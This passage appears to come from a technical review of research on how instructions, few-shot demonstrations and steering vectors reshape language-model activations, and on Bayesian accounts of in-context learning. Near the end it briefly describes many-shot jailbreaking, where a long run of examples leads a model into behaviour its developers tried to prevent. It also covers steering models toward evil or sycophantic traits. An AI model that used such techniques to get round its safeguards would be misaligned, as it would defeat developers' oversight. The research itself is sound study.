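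On three personality traits (evil, sycophantic and prone to hallucination), they adjusted the strength of each edit until the responses were as coherent as with an instruction. The table shows how strongly the responses then expressed the trait, out of 100. Every edit in it except the average difference was trained to match activations:

| Method | Llama 3.2 3B | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen2.5 7B |
|---|---|---|---|
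| Average difference, one layer | 28.9 | 30.2 | 34.8 |
| Trained constant vector, one layer | 57.4 | 50.1 | 48.8 |
| Token-dependent edit, one layer | 66.8 | 74.7 | 60.9 |
| Trained constant vectors, all layers | 95.8 | 91.3 | 83.6 |
| Token-dependent edits, all layers | 92.5 | 96.4 | 83.9 |
| Instruction in the prompt | 91.5 | 95.7 | 71.6 |

For edits to a single layer, varying the strength by token raised the score by 9 to 25 points. For edits to all layers, varying the strength made little difference, and constant vectors did slightly better in the smallest model. So prompts do affect some tokens more than others, but an edit can produce the same trait without copying that variation.

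The activations suggest why. Heyman and Vandeputte took the difference between an edit's effect and $\Delta_i$, and divided its length by the length of $\Delta_i$. A ratio of 0 is a perfect match, and a ratio of 1 is no better than making no edit. A constant steering vector can easily have a ratio above 1. For example, if the instruction adds $z$ at some token and the vector adds $3z$, the ratio is 2.

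For sycophancy in Llama 3.2 3B, the single-layer edits had ratios above 1 in the layer where they acted but below 1 in later layers, so the rest of the network seems to partly correct an unnatural edit. Constant vectors in all layers also came fairly close to the prompted activations, apparently because later layers redistributed their effect among the tokens. The token-dependent edits in all layers came closest. From layer 10 onward, they matched the prompted activations better than a differently worded instruction for the same trait did.

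Even this match doesn't identify the directions the instruction uses. The vectors learned for the constant and token-dependent edits had low cosine similarity to each other, even in layers where both edits reproduced the prompted activations well. All the layers' vectors were trained together, so each was partly shaped by its effect on later layers. Heyman and Vandeputte recommend studying a particular layer by replacing the instruction's effect in that layer alone while the rest of the network still runs on the full prompt.

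They also tested 500 concepts in each of two Gemma 2 models, on a benchmark scored from 0 to 2. Token-dependent edits in all layers scored 0.871 in the 2B model and 1.120 in the 9B model, compared with 0.731 and 1.075 for prompting. But the edits made the 2B model's answers less relevant to the question. Among single-layer edits trained to match activations in the 9B model, the constant vector did as well as the token-dependent one (0.903 and 0.900).

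### Instructions that one direction can't express

The method had more trouble with instructions about format, such as writing in JSON or avoiding commas. The table gives the percentage of responses that followed the instruction:

| Method | Phi-3 mini | Gemma 2 2B | Mistral 7B | Gemma 2 9B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No instruction or edit | 11.9% | 10.6% | 6.8% | 11.4% |
| Constant vector, one layer, trained on responses | 11.6% | 10.7% | 19.0% | 13.4% |
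| Token-dependent, one layer, trained on responses | 62.8% | 54.9% | 62.7% | 66.1% |
| Token-dependent, all layers, trained on responses | 69.0% | 68.7% | 61.1% | 71.9% |
| Token-dependent, all layers, trained on activations | 48.8% | 61.2% | 54.1% | 71.3% |
| Instruction in the prompt | 72.5% | 66.8% | 61.8% | 85.7% |

Here a constant vector in one layer had almost no effect in three of the four models, while the token-dependent version worked well. But for several types of instruction, training to match the prompted activations barely reduced the error. Heyman and Vandeputte infer that an edit along one direction can't reproduce the effect of these instructions. JSON, for example, needs a bracket in one place and a colon in another, and a single direction may not be able to make each more likely in the right place.

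Part of the gap comes from the design of the test. Five of the twelve types of instruction contain a detail that varies, such as the number of sections to write, but the test used a single edit for all versions of each type. When these five types are excluded, the all-layer edits trained on responses beat prompting in three of the four models. The edits trained to match activations still did worse than prompting in all four, so the varying details don't explain the whole gap.

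Training on responses generally worked better because the edit could depart from the prompted activations where that helped. The most successful edits in this test are therefore weaker evidence of what the instruction does inside the model. In-context learning could present the same problem. For a task with a one-word answer, only the activations leading to that word matter, but an answer of many tokens may need a different change at each token. Task Operator, the affine replay method, lost much of its accuracy on reversing a list when it left the answer tokens unedited.

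### Five kinds of map between two prompts

Measuring how much the change varies from one input to another requires a different comparison. In Cheng and Kriegeskorte (2026), in *Decomposing how prompting steers behavior*, the model receives the same texts or images with two different instructions. Prompt A might ask about the topic of a story, and prompt B about its emotion. Cheng and Kriegeskorte recorded the activation at the last token of the prompt for each story, then looked for a single map that turns the prompt-A activations into the prompt-B ones. They tried five kinds, each more flexible than the one before:

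| Map | Formula | What it can do to a set of activations |
|---|---|---|
| Translation | $h + b$ | Shift them all by the same vector |
| Rotation and uniform scaling | $c\,Qh + b$ | Also turn or reflect the whole set and change its size |
| Rotation and axis scaling | $D\,Qh + b$ | Also stretch each axis by a different amount |
| Affine | $Mh + b$ | Also mix the entries in any linear way |
| Nonlinear | $g(h) + b$ | Also bend the set |

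Here $Q$ is a rotation or reflection, $c$ is a number, $D$ is a diagonal matrix, $M$ is any matrix and $g$ is a small neural network. Translation is the additive edit. The team fitted each map on four-fifths of the inputs and tested it on the rest, measuring how much of the squared change it explained:

$$R^2 = 1 - \frac{\sum_i \lVert h_i^B - f(h_i^A)\rVert^2}{\sum_i \lVert h_i^B - h_i^A\rVert^2} .$$

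They used three language models and three models that also take images, with six datasets in all. Translation explained the largest share of the change and dominated in early layers. The step to affine maps added the next largest share, followed by rotation with uniform scaling. Axis scaling and the nonlinear network added the least. The components other than translation contributed mainly in middle and late layers. OPT-2.7B depended less on translation in its early layers than Llama 3 8B and Qwen3 8B did.

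A map can explain nearly all the change and still miss what matters for the task. Suppose four stories have these two-dimensional activations:

| Story | Prompt A (topic) | Prompt B (emotion) |
|---|---|---|
| Joyful, about a career | (2, 1) | (11, 2) |
| Sad, about a career | (2, −1) | (11, −2) |
| Joyful, about a family | (−2, 1) | (9, 2) |
| Sad, about a family | (−2, −1) | (9, −2) |

Adding (10, 0) to every prompt-A activation explains 98% of the squared change. But each story is closest to the other story on its topic under prompt A, and to the one with the same emotion under prompt B. Adding the same vector to every activation can't cause this regrouping, because it leaves all the distances between them unchanged. Rotation and uniform scaling can't cause it either, because they don't change which story is closest to which. The regrouping comes from halving the first entry of each activation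 and doubling the second.

Cheng and Kriegeskorte tested the groupings by patching the mapped activation into a run with prompt A, at the last token in one layer. They then compared the distances between activations with those that prompt B's task requires, such as small distances between stories with the same emotion. Axis scaling improved the match but did not come close to the grouping under prompt B, whereas affine maps did. The nonlinear network did somewhat better than affine maps, but this gain was smaller than the one from axis scaling to affine maps.

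### What the patched models answered

Translation alone changed many answers, and more flexible maps generally brought them closer to prompt B's. In one test, prompt A asked whether there were people in a photograph and prompt B asked how many. For LLaVA-OneVision, translation in layer 22 changed "yes" to "five" for one image and "four" for another, the same answers that the actual prompt-B activations gave. Qwen3-VL still answered that there were people in the image after translation, but answered that there were four after an affine edit.

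The starting prompt also mattered. When prompt A was "What is 2+2?", translation made LLaVA-OneVision answer "two" for six of the seven images shown, including two images with no people and one with five. Rotation with uniform scaling gave the right number for those three. A fixed vector could evidently make the model give a count, but after an irrelevant question it usually couldn't make the count depend on the image. After the question about people, the activation probably contained more of the information needed to count them. This matters for replay because, given a zero-shot prompt such as "fast →", the model may also fail to gather information that it would have gathered if it had known the task.

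Cheng and Kriegeskorte conclude that an affine map describes the effect of their prompts well across a set of inputs, though this applies only to the kinds of inputs they tested. They fitted the map for Llama 3 8B, whose matrix has about 17 million entries, to roughly 1,500 stories. Ridge regression limits overfitting, and the test stories were new, but they covered the same eight topics and eight emotions as the training stories. When the team applied maps fitted on emotional stories to passages in different writing styles, translation explained much less of the change in deep layers. Maps fitted to reworded versions of an instruction transferred better, at least in Llama.

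The small gain from nonlinear maps is also a lower bound, because the network had only 512 hidden units and a larger one might have explained more. Each patch changed only one token in one layer, so these tests don't show whether affine maps could reproduce a prompt's effect on the whole network.

### One edited token in place of an added one

Zhu and Zhu (2026), in *One Token Can Be Enough*, studied theoretically when changing the activation of an existing token would have the same effect on an attention head as adding a new token to the prompt.

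Suppose the last token of the input, $t$, has the value vector (0, 8) and receives an unnormalised attention of 1. An added prompt token, $p$, has the value vector (4, 0) and receives an attention of 3. Together they contribute $1\,(0, 8) + 3\,(4, 0) = (12, 8)$ to the head's weighted sum, and 4 to the total attention that the head divides by. A single token with the value vector (3, 2) and an attention of 4 would contribute the same. The edit to $t$ therefore has to change its value vector to (3, 2), the pair's weighted average, and raise its attention to 4, the pair's total.

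With $a_t$ and $a_p$ for the two amounts of attention, Zhu and Zhu's edit adds

$$r = \frac{a_p}{a_t + a_p}\,(h_p - h_t) + c\,z ,$$

where $W_V$ and $W_K$ are the matrices that produce the head's values and keys. The first term gives the token the right value. The direction $z$ has to change the token's attention without changing its value, so the theorem requires some $z$ with

$$W_V z = 0 \quad\text{and}\quad q^{\top} W_K z \neq 0 ,$$

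for the attention query $q$ of the token that reads from this head. The number $c$ then sets the attention to the required total.

This condition is usually easy to meet. An activation in a large language model has thousands of entries and a head's value vector often has about a hundred, so $W_V$ maps many directions to zero. The match therefore exists for almost any head and any added token, whether the token comes from a demonstration or an instruction. This makes it little evidence of what a trained model has learned, and the same is true of the identities that rewrite demonstrations as an edit.

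The edited token may no longer match the pair when the attention query changes. In the example, a different query might give weights of 3 to $t$ and 1 to $p$. The pair's average value would then be (1, 6), but the edited token would still have the value (3, 2). The two will still match if the change in the query is at right angles to both $W_K(h_p - h_t)$ and $W_K r$. With one added token and queries of 128 entries, the query can therefore change in at least 126 independent directions without breaking the match.

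Each further token can remove another direction. With $m$ prompt tokens and the same vector added to $k$ existing tokens, there can be up to $m + k$ constraints, because the query must preserve the relative attention among all these tokens as well as the effect of the edit. If $m + k$ reaches 128, there may be no freedom left. A prompt with eight worked mathematics problems would easily exceed that. Editing more tokens doesn't help, since it also adds constraints. An inexact match can still be close, because the error grows at most in proportion to how far the query moves in the constrained directions.

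Zhu and Zhu tested these predictions on 100 examples in OLMo 3 7B, using the model's real attention, which includes normalisation and positional information that the theorem leaves out. The number of free directions fell as they added prompt tokens or edited more of the existing ones. In a test with four prompt tokens and four edited tokens, the error was very small when the query stayed within the free directions and grew as the query moved away from them. Errors were generally larger with more tokens.

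These results concern the output of attention, and matching a whole layer is harder. The same vector has to work for every head in the layer, and Zhu and Zhu construct an example with two heads in which a vector can match either one but not both. In other cases, the heads' errors cancel when the output matrix combines them. Zhu and Zhu don't claim a match across layers, where an edit also changes the attention queries in later layers.

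Zhu and Zhu also fitted a vector to all the heads of a layer together and compared it with an ordinary steering vector for safe behaviour, calculated as the average difference in activations between two sets of texts. The two vectors had a positive cosine similarity at every depth tested, which they describe as partial alignment. This makes the theory more relevant to practical steering vectors, but it doesn't show that such vectors reproduce what a prompt does.

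### Brief edits with lasting effects

A prompt influences a response without any further intervention while the model writes. Zhu and Zhu tested whether a steering vector could do the same. In their method, Prefix Steering, they added the vector only at the last token of the prompt, or at that token and the next four. They used ordinary steering vectors, not ones built from the theorem.

In two Qwen3 and two OLMo 3 models, these brief edits often kept much of the effect of steering every token, while doing less damage to accuracy on other questions. The tasks covered safety, sentiment, politeness and two formats for the final answer to a mathematics problem. Prompting did well on sentiment, politeness and putting the answer in a box. Steering did better than prompting on safety and on giving the answer in plain text, perhaps because an instruction alone didn't overcome the models' tendency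 to box mathematical answers.

An edit to fewer tokens generally has to be stronger to have the same effect. If a vector of strength $\lambda$ is added to two tokens that receive ¼ and ¾ of the attention, an edit to the first token alone needs a strength of $4\lambda$ to contribute the same amount. Zhu and Zhu prove that scaling the strength this way gives an approximate match when the edit changes the attention scores only slightly. When they compared editing one token with editing 128, the predicted strength gave the lowest average error of the strengths they tried. That strength isn't necessarily the best for controlling behaviour, because exactly reproducing the effect of steering at every token would also reproduce the damage to accuracy.

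In one example, the edited model began its reply to a harmful request with "Sorry" and went on to refuse. The edit may have produced only the first word, since a model that has just apologised is likely to continue with a refusal. The results on answer format are harder to explain this way, because the effect appears after a stretch of reasoning. The edited token's keys and values also remain available to every later token, so the edit could keep influencing the output through attention. Zhu and Zhu's experiments don't separate these two explanations. One test would be to give an unedited model the edited model's opening words and see whether it continues in the same way.

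Heyman and Vandeputte compared runs with and without an instruction, using the same response in both, and showed that the instruction keeps changing activations long after the first word. They didn't show that the instructed behaviour depends on those later changes. If the opening words of the response are enough to sustain the behaviour, an edit to the activations could omit most of the per-token differences and still produce it.

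### From instructions to demonstrations

In all three studies, the change that best imitates a prompt depends on the activations it acts on. Heyman and Vandeputte found that the strength of the effect varies from token to token, Cheng and Kriegeskorte found that a matrix is needed to regroup the inputs, and Zhu and Zhu found that the change depends on the attention query. All three studies also found that a fixed vector can often change the model's behaviour without reproducing the prompt's effect exactly.

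None of these studies measured the change that examples in the prompt make to activations. Heyman and Vandeputte's definition covers such examples, but their experiments used instructions, and Cheng and Kriegeskorte list the absence of examples as a limitation. None of the studies traced how the network computes the change.

When Kwon and colleagues designed their edit to the final activation, they found that a fixed vector couldn't capture how the effect of demonstrations varies between queries. This direct evidence agrees with the results for instructions, but it concerns only the end of the network, where the activations already reflect the answer to each query.

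Subtracting the average zero-shot activation from the average activation with demonstrations gives a single vector for the shift, but on at least one task, demonstrations also rearrange the activations. *Few-Shot Demonstrations Elicit the Use of In-Context World Representations in LLMs* (2026) examines activations as a model reads a random walk, a sequence of steps between the connected points of a graph. Probes trained to recover the graph from activations with demonstrations failed on zero-shot activations. This could happen even if demonstrations shifted every activation by the same amount, since a probe tuned to one region may fail in another. But the subspaces that contained the graph's structure also overlapped less as the number of demonstrations changed, with an especially large gap between none and a few. A uniform shift can't cause that, because it leaves the differences between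 the activations for different points of the graph unchanged.

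## Learning curves and the account of examples as evidence

Researchers can also study the effect of examples without looking at activations, by recording how a model's answers change as they add more examples to the prompt. On the Bayesian account, each example is evidence about which task the model faces, so the resulting learning curve should follow the rules of probability. Researchers can test this account from outputs alone, but a good fit can't show which parts of the network produce the curve.

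### Inferring the task

In the account of Xie and colleagues, the model averages the answers that the possible tasks, or concepts, would give, weighting each by its probability given the prompt. Bayes' rule supplies the weights:

$$p(\text{task} \mid \text{prompt}) \propto p(\text{prompt} \mid \text{task})\; p(\text{task}).$$

Suppose that a model considers only two tasks for the antonym prompt: French translation, with a prior probability of 99%, and antonyms, with 1%. Suppose also that the right opposite has a probability of 0.8 if the task is antonyms and 0.001 if it is translation. Each demonstration then multiplies the odds in favour of antonyms by 0.8/0.001, or 800:

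| Demonstrations | Odds, antonyms to translation | Probability of antonyms | Probability that "slow" follows "fast →" |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1 : 99 | 1% | 0.9% |
| hot → cold | 800 : 99 | 89% | 71% |
| hot → cold, tall → short | 640,000 : 99 | 99.98% | 80% |

One demonstration is nearly enough to tell the two tasks apart here because their outputs are so different. Tasks that often give the same output would take more demonstrations.

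Real prompts pose a further problem, because they don't look like the text that models train on. A biography might give a person's name, then nationality, then occupation. A prompt such as "Albert Einstein was German, Mahatma Gandhi was Indian" instead goes from a nationality to another person's name, which is unusual in a biography. Xie and colleagues proved that an ideal predictor of the training text still finds the right concept as demonstrations accumulate, if each one adds more information about the concept than the unnatural transitions between demonstrations remove. After $n$ demonstrations, the evidence for a wrong concept relative to the right one is $e^{n r}$, where $r$ approaches a negative number, so this ratio shrinks toward zero. Longer demonstrations also help, because they carry more information.

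The proof assumes a network that has fitted its training text perfectly. To see what real networks do, Xie and colleagues trained small networks on artificial text generated from five concepts. Accuracy rose with the number and length of the demonstrations, but not when all the training text came from one concept or when any word could follow any other at random. The transformers' accuracy varied by 10–40% depending on the order of the same four demonstrations.

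LSTMs, an older type of network without attention, did even better than transformers. In one setting, an LSTM scored 95.8% and the largest transformer 84.7%. The right training text can therefore produce in-context learning without the attention heads that other accounts are based on.

Xie and colleagues tested a transformer on prompts from five concepts that were absent from its training text, and it failed. It could use demonstrations to select a known task but not to learn a new one. Bayesian inference in general doesn't have this limit, because a prior can cover tasks that never appeared in training. The small transformers that solve regression problems with new slopes have such a prior.

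### Recognising a known task

An experiment with random labels seemed to show that language models use examples only to select tasks they already know. Min, Lyu and colleagues (2022), in *Rethinking the Role of Demonstrations*, tested six models with up to 175 billion weights on 26 classification and multiple-choice datasets. They gave each model 16 demonstrations and replaced the correct labels with random ones, so a glowing film review might be labeled "negative". Scores fell by only 2.6 points on average in classification and 1.7 in multiple choice.

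This is partly because random labels are often right by chance, about half the time with two classes. But in several tests, labels that were always wrong also preserved most of the benefit of demonstrations. The largest loss was nearly 10 points, for GPT-J in classification.

Other features of the demonstrations mattered more. Replacing the inputs with unrelated sentences usually lowered scores by 3–16 points. When the models predicted labels directly, replacing the labels with random English words lowered scores by 5–16 points. Giving only inputs or only labels was about as bad as giving no demonstrations. Min and colleagues conclude that the models do not learn new tasks from their prompts, if learning means picking up which inputs go with which labels.

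The Bayesian account can explain this result. Film reviews followed by "positive" or "negative" are strong evidence that the task is the familiar one of judging sentiment, even if some of the labels are wrong. A model that has recognised the task can answer using what it learned in training.

The finding doesn't hold for every kind of demonstration. Randomly paired numbers would not show that the rule in the numerical prompt is doubling. In experiments by Todd and colleagues, shuffling the outputs also greatly reduced accuracy on antonyms and similar tasks.

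### Learning a new mapping

Pan, Gao and colleagues (2023), in *What In-Context Learning "Learns" In-Context*, separated two abilities. Task recognition means identifying a familiar task from the inputs and labels, without using how they are paired. Task learning means picking up a new mapping from the pairs themselves. Researchers can separate the two by changing the labels:

| Labels in the demonstrations | Label for a favourable review | What a high score requires |
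|---|---|---|
| Correct | "positive" | Recognition, learning or both |
| Random | "positive" or "negative", by chance | Recognition |
| Arbitrary symbols, used consistently | "1" | Learning |
| Flipped | "negative" | Learning that overrides the usual meaning |

Pan and colleagues tested GPT-3, LLaMA and OPT models on 16 datasets with the first three kinds of label. With random labels, accuracy stayed roughly flat as models grew or demonstrations increased, although even the smallest models did better than guessing. With arbitrary symbols, small models gained little from extra demonstrations, while large models kept improving. Given 32 demonstrations, the largest models did much better with arbitrary symbols than with random labels.

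A model can succeed with symbols as labels while learning little that is new. It could recognise the task as sentiment classification and learn only that "1" stands for "positive". Pan and colleagues acknowledge this possibility and say it may be an advanced form of task recognition.

*In-Context Learning Learns Label Relationships but Is Not Conventional Learning* (Kossen, Gal and Rainforth, 2023) tested models on a task they couldn't have seen in training. The researchers used private messages between two of them, and the model had to identify who wrote each one. Llama 2 models did significantly better than chance, and they improved with more demonstrations. Training may have taught the models about writing styles in general, but they could only have learned these two people's styles from the prompt.

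Kossen and colleagues also repeated the random-label test with as many demonstrations as would fit in the prompt, and measured the probability of the right label as well as accuracy. Accuracy doesn't change if that probability falls from 95% to 60% on a two-class task. In Llama 2 70B, random labels lowered the average log-probability of the right label on film reviews by 0.51, which is equivalent to making the label about 40% less probable. They attribute the small effects in the earlier study mainly to its use of accuracy, its limit of 16 demonstrations and its mostly smaller models. Some of its tasks may have been too hard for the models even with correct labels.

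### Flipped labels

Flipped labels are a harder test, because the demonstrations contradict what the label words mean. In *Larger language models do in-context learning differently*, Wei and colleagues (2023) scored answers against the usual labels, so a model that followed the flipped demonstrations perfectly would score 0%. One of OpenAI's larger models, text-davinci-002, dropped from 90.3% with normal labels to 22.5% with flipped ones. Small models mostly stayed at or above 50%. *Why Larger Language Models Do In-context Learning Differently?* (2024) reports the same effect of size in Llama models.

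Factors other than size also mattered. The original 175-billion-weight GPT-3 fell only to about chance. Google's PaLM fell as low as 31%, but versions trained to follow instructions never fell below chance. That training still made models better at learning arbitrary labels such as "Foo" and "Bar". Wei and colleagues infer that it strengthens the ability to learn a mapping, but strengthens reliance on the usual meanings of words even more.

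Later results are mixed. Krishna Kumar (2025), in *Semantic Anchors in In-Context Learning*, gave Llama 3.1 8B eight flipped demonstrations and found that its accuracy on two sets of film reviews was 47–48%, so it followed the new labels only about half the time. However, the prompt also told the model to classify the sentiment as "POS" or "NEG", which instructs it to use the words normally. *Fine-Tuned In-Context Learners for Efficient Adaptation* (2025) tested questions about whether a series of steps leads back to its starting point, with the answers flipped, and reports that prompting alone did very badly while fine-tuning did much better.

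When the examples in a prompt have flipped labels, a Bayesian learner with a strong prior for the usual meanings should keep predicting the usual labels at first. With enough examples, it should switch to the flipped labels, unless its prior gives the flipped task zero probability. Kossen and colleagues found, however, that performance levelled off before the models fully switched. They also found that examples near the query had more influence on the models' predictions, whereas a simple Bayesian learner would weigh all examples equally.

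Wang, Tang and colleagues found that task recognition and task learning compete while a model trains, and that stronger competition correlates with worse in-context learning (*Investigating the Pre-Training Dynamics of In-Context Learning*, 2024). Looking for a single learning curve that covers both may therefore be a mistake.

### The martingale test

Falck, Wang and Holmes (2024), in *Is In-Context Learning in Large Language Models Bayesian?*, object that language models break a rule that every Bayesian learner must follow. The rule concerns exchangeable data, meaning data whose order carries no information, such as repeated flips of the same coin. After $n$ observations $Z_1, \ldots, Z_n$, a Bayesian's prediction for the next one must equal the prediction for any later one:

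$$p(Z_{n+1} = z \mid Z_{1:n}) = p(Z_{n+k} = z \mid Z_{1:n}) \quad \text{for every } k \ge 1 .$$

This is the martingale property. Suppose a coin has landed heads three times and tails once, and that every bias was equally likely beforehand. The probability of heads on the next flip is $(3+1)/(4+2) = 2/3$. After another head it would rise to 5/7, and after a tail it would fall to 4/7. The prediction for the flip after next is the average of these,

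$$\tfrac23\cdot\tfrac57 + \tfrac13\cdot\tfrac47 = \tfrac23 ,$$

the same as before. Imagining an extra flip can't provide new information about the coin, so it shouldn't change the prediction on average.

Falck and colleagues gave Llama 2 7B, Mistral 7B and several GPT models a series of observations and had them generate more. They checked whether the generated data drifted further than a standard Bayesian model's would. After 50 coin flips, most models passed when they generated 25 more, with GPT-4 the main exception, but failures were more common when they generated 100. With numbers drawn from a bell curve, all the models except GPT-3.5 clearly failed in the main test. In some models, uncertainty also shrank more slowly with extra data than it would in a Bayesian model. Falck and colleagues conclude that in-context learning is not Bayesian.

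Failures on long sequences are weaker evidence than failures on short ones, because small errors build up. A model with a 1% chance of going wrong at each step has a 22% chance of going wrong at least once in 25 steps and a 63% chance in 100. Falck and colleagues kept most sequences short for this reason.

The test also assumes that a Bayesian model would treat the data as exchangeable, which Xie and colleagues do not assume. In their theory, the demonstrations in a prompt are not independent under the distribution of the training text, so even an ideal predictor may be sensitive to their order. *Variational Uncertainty Decomposition for In-Context Learning* (2025) identifies dependence on token position as a clear violation of exchangeability, and treats Bayesian inference as only an approximation to what models do. The failures therefore rule out only Bayesian inference that ignores order.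 However, allowing order to matter makes the Bayesian account harder to test, because almost any effect of order could be attributed to an unusual prior.

Gupta, Corona and colleagues (2025) partly answer this in *Enough Coin Flips Can Make LLMs Act Bayesian*. They found that models often start with a biased prior about a coin but broadly update it as Bayes' rule requires, so most errors come from the prior. This doesn't directly contradict the martingale results, because a model can update sensibly on the flips it is shown and still drift when it generates its own.

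*BayesBench* (2026) reports less accurate updates. Its test showed models 100 coin flips one at a time and asked them to predict the next. Their predictions moved in the right direction, but smaller models often stayed too close to 50%, and larger ones often went too far towards 0% or 100%. A bad prior probably doesn't explain the larger models' errors, because 100 flips should outweigh most priors. The form of the question may be partly responsible, since a model that believes a coin lands heads 75% of the time might still answer "heads" with near certainty because that is the best single guess.

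### Putting demonstrations and steering on one scale

Bigelow and colleagues use a looser Bayesian model that allows evidence to count for less than it ideally should. It predicts the combined effect of demonstrations and an additive edit, or steering vector. They consider one concept $c$, such as a personality trait, and its complement $c'$, which covers all other behaviour. For a prompt $x$, Bayes' rule gives

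$$\log\frac{p(c \mid x)}{p(c' \mid x)} = \log\frac{p(c)}{p(c')} + \log\frac{p(x \mid c)}{p(x \mid c')} .$$

On this scale, called log-odds, 0 means a probability of 50%, and each piece of evidence is added to the total. The first term on the right is the prior, written as a constant $b$, and the second is the evidence from the demonstrations.

If all demonstrations counted equally, $N$ of them would contribute an amount proportional to $N$. In practice, a language model's error on the $n$th demonstration tends to fall as a power of $n$, so later demonstrations have less effect. Bigelow and colleagues therefore use a discount that Wurgaft and colleagues had applied to small transformers. If the $n$th demonstration contributes $A/n^{\alpha}$, with $\alpha$ between 0 and 1, the total is approximately

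$$\int_0^N \frac{A}{n^{\alpha}}\,dn = \frac{A}{1-\alpha}\,N^{1-\alpha} = \gamma N^{1-\alpha}.$$

The edit changes an activation $h$ to $h + m\,d$, where $d$ is the steering vector and $m$ its strength. Bigelow and colleagues assume that the log-odds can be read from the activation by a linear formula, $w^{\top}h$ plus a constant. The edit then raises them by $m\,w^{\top}d$. With $a$ for $w^{\top}d$, which is the same for every prompt, the full model is

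$$\text{log-odds} = a\,m + b + \gamma N^{1-\alpha}, \qquad p(c \mid x) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-\text{log-odds}}}.$$

Suppose $b = -6$, $\gamma = 1$, $\alpha = 0.5$ and $a = 2$. Without steering, the log-odds are $\sqrt N - 6$, and with a strength of 1 they are $\sqrt N - 4$:

| Demonstrations | Log-odds, $m = 0$ | Probability, $m = 0$ | Log-odds, $m = 1$ | Probability, $m = 1$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −6 | 0.2% | −4 | 1.8% |
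| 4 | −4 | 1.8% | −2 | 12% |
| 16 | −2 | 12% | 0 | 50% |
| 36 | 0 | 50% | 2 | 88% |
| 64 | 2 | 88% | 4 | 98% |
| 100 | 4 | 98% | 6 | 99.8% |

The probability reaches 50% at 36 demonstrations without steering and at 16 with it. In general, this crossover is at

$$N^* = \left[-\frac{a\,m + b}{\gamma}\right]^{1/(1-\alpha)} .$$

Belief changes steadily on the log-odds scale, but the probability stays low for a long time and then rises quickly. This could explain why a long prompt seems to have little effect until a few more examples change the model's behaviour. Bigelow and colleagues apply this idea to many-shot jailbreaking, in which a long series of examples leads a model into behaviour its developers tried to prevent.

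### How well the model fits

Most of the tests used Llama 3.1 8B and five personality traits or outlooks that the model doesn't normally show. Each question asked the model whether it would say a given statement, and the demonstrations answered similar questions as a person with the trait would. Bigelow and colleagues varied the number of demonstrations from 0 to 128 and tested each number at a range of steering strengths. For every combination, they averaged the probability of the answer that matched the trait over 100 randomly chosen prompts. They fitted $a$, $b$, $\gamma$ and $\alpha$ separately for each trait.

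To test the fit, they left out a few neighbouring steering strengths at a time and predicted the results for those strengths from the rest. The predictions had an average correlation of 0.98 with the model's actual probabilities. For Qwen2.5 7B, Gemma 2 9B and Llama 3.1 70B, the correlations were 0.97–0.98. The 70B model needed far fewer demonstrations to adopt a trait.

These correlations are weaker evidence for the formula than they seem. The curves are smooth, so results at nearby strengths are a good guide to the ones left out. The test did not check whether the formula could predict a new trait from old ones. Many of the probabilities are also close to 0 or 1, which makes a high correlation easier to reach. The correlation fell to 0.87 for traits the model already tended to express.

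Averaging over prompts may also produce a smooth curve that no single prompt follows. If each prompt made the model switch abruptly, but at a different number of demonstrations, the average would still rise gradually. Bigelow and colleagues say their formula fits averages better than individual results. The formula also uses only the number of demonstrations, so it can't represent effects of their order. Kossen and colleagues found one such effect, that recent demonstrations have more influence.

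In a separate test, Llama had to learn swapped labels for the sentiment of financial news. The correlation was 0.96. Llama eventually adopted the swapped labels, but it needed many more demonstrations than it had needed for the traits. Krishna Kumar's eight demonstrations may therefore have been too few to show whether it can override the labels' usual meanings.

The formula holds only for moderate steering. At high strengths, the probability of the matching answer drifted towards 50%, even after many demonstrations. Steering worked in only one or a few layers, such as layer 12 of Llama 3.1 8B, and had no clear effect on Phi-4-mini. All the main tests used a choice between a concept and its complement, so it's unclear how the formula would extend to a prompt with more than two possible tasks, such as antonyms, translation or comparatives.

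### Additive effects and separate routes

Because the effects add on the log-odds scale, the same edit can change the probability slightly in one prompt and greatly in another. In the worked example, an edit of strength 1 raises the probability by less than two percentage points with no demonstrations and by 38 points with 16 or 36. A replay experiment that tested this edit only on zero-shot prompts would find almost no effect.

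Todd and colleagues' function vectors may be an example. In Llama 2 70B, they raised accuracy by 76 percentage points on zero-shot prompts but by only 44 on prompts with shuffled labels. In log-odds, the increases are closer, at 4.1 and 3.2. In their other two models, the increases in log-odds were also similar, at about 3. Much of the higher accuracy with shuffled labels could therefore come from a higher starting accuracy. The comparison is rough, because the share of correct answers isn't the same as the model's belief in a task.

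Additivity also rules out some explanations of steering. If the vector made the model give more weight to each demonstration, it would change $\gamma$, so it would have no effect without demonstrations and a growing effect as they accumulated. Bigelow and colleagues instead found a roughly constant shift in log-odds, which they interpret as a change in the prior.

The formula doesn't require this interpretation, since a constant shift could equally represent a fixed amount of extra evidence. Both would add the same number to the log-odds. But the shift differs from adding a fixed number of demonstrations, because each new demonstration adds less than the last while the vector's effect stays the same. In the worked example, a vector strength of 1 has the same effect as 4 extra demonstrations when the prompt has none, and the same effect as 20 extra demonstrations when it already has 16.

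A simple preference for one answer can't explain the results either. "Yes" was the matching answer to half the questions and "No" to the other half, so a vector that only made "Yes" more likely would help on some questions and hurt equally on others. The edit must affect how later layers answer each question. This fits the idea that the vector changes something like a belief in the trait, which those layers then apply.

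However, the vector may not reproduce what demonstrations do inside the network. Bigelow and colleagues built it by comparing activations after matching and non-matching answers, not by comparing prompts with and without demonstrations. The edit also acts at one layer, while demonstrations act through attention in many layers. Both could still have the same effect on the answer if the later layers combine them into one total.

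Another result suggests that demonstrations and steering don't simply move activations along the same line. When Bigelow and colleagues put demonstrations before the questions used to build the steering vector, a single demonstration sharply changed the vector's direction. At equal length, the vectors built with demonstrations also had weaker effects than the original one. The researchers expected the opposite and have no explanation. Steering can replace some of the demonstrations needed to change a model's answer, but the fixed vector may not match the change those demonstrations make to the model's activations.
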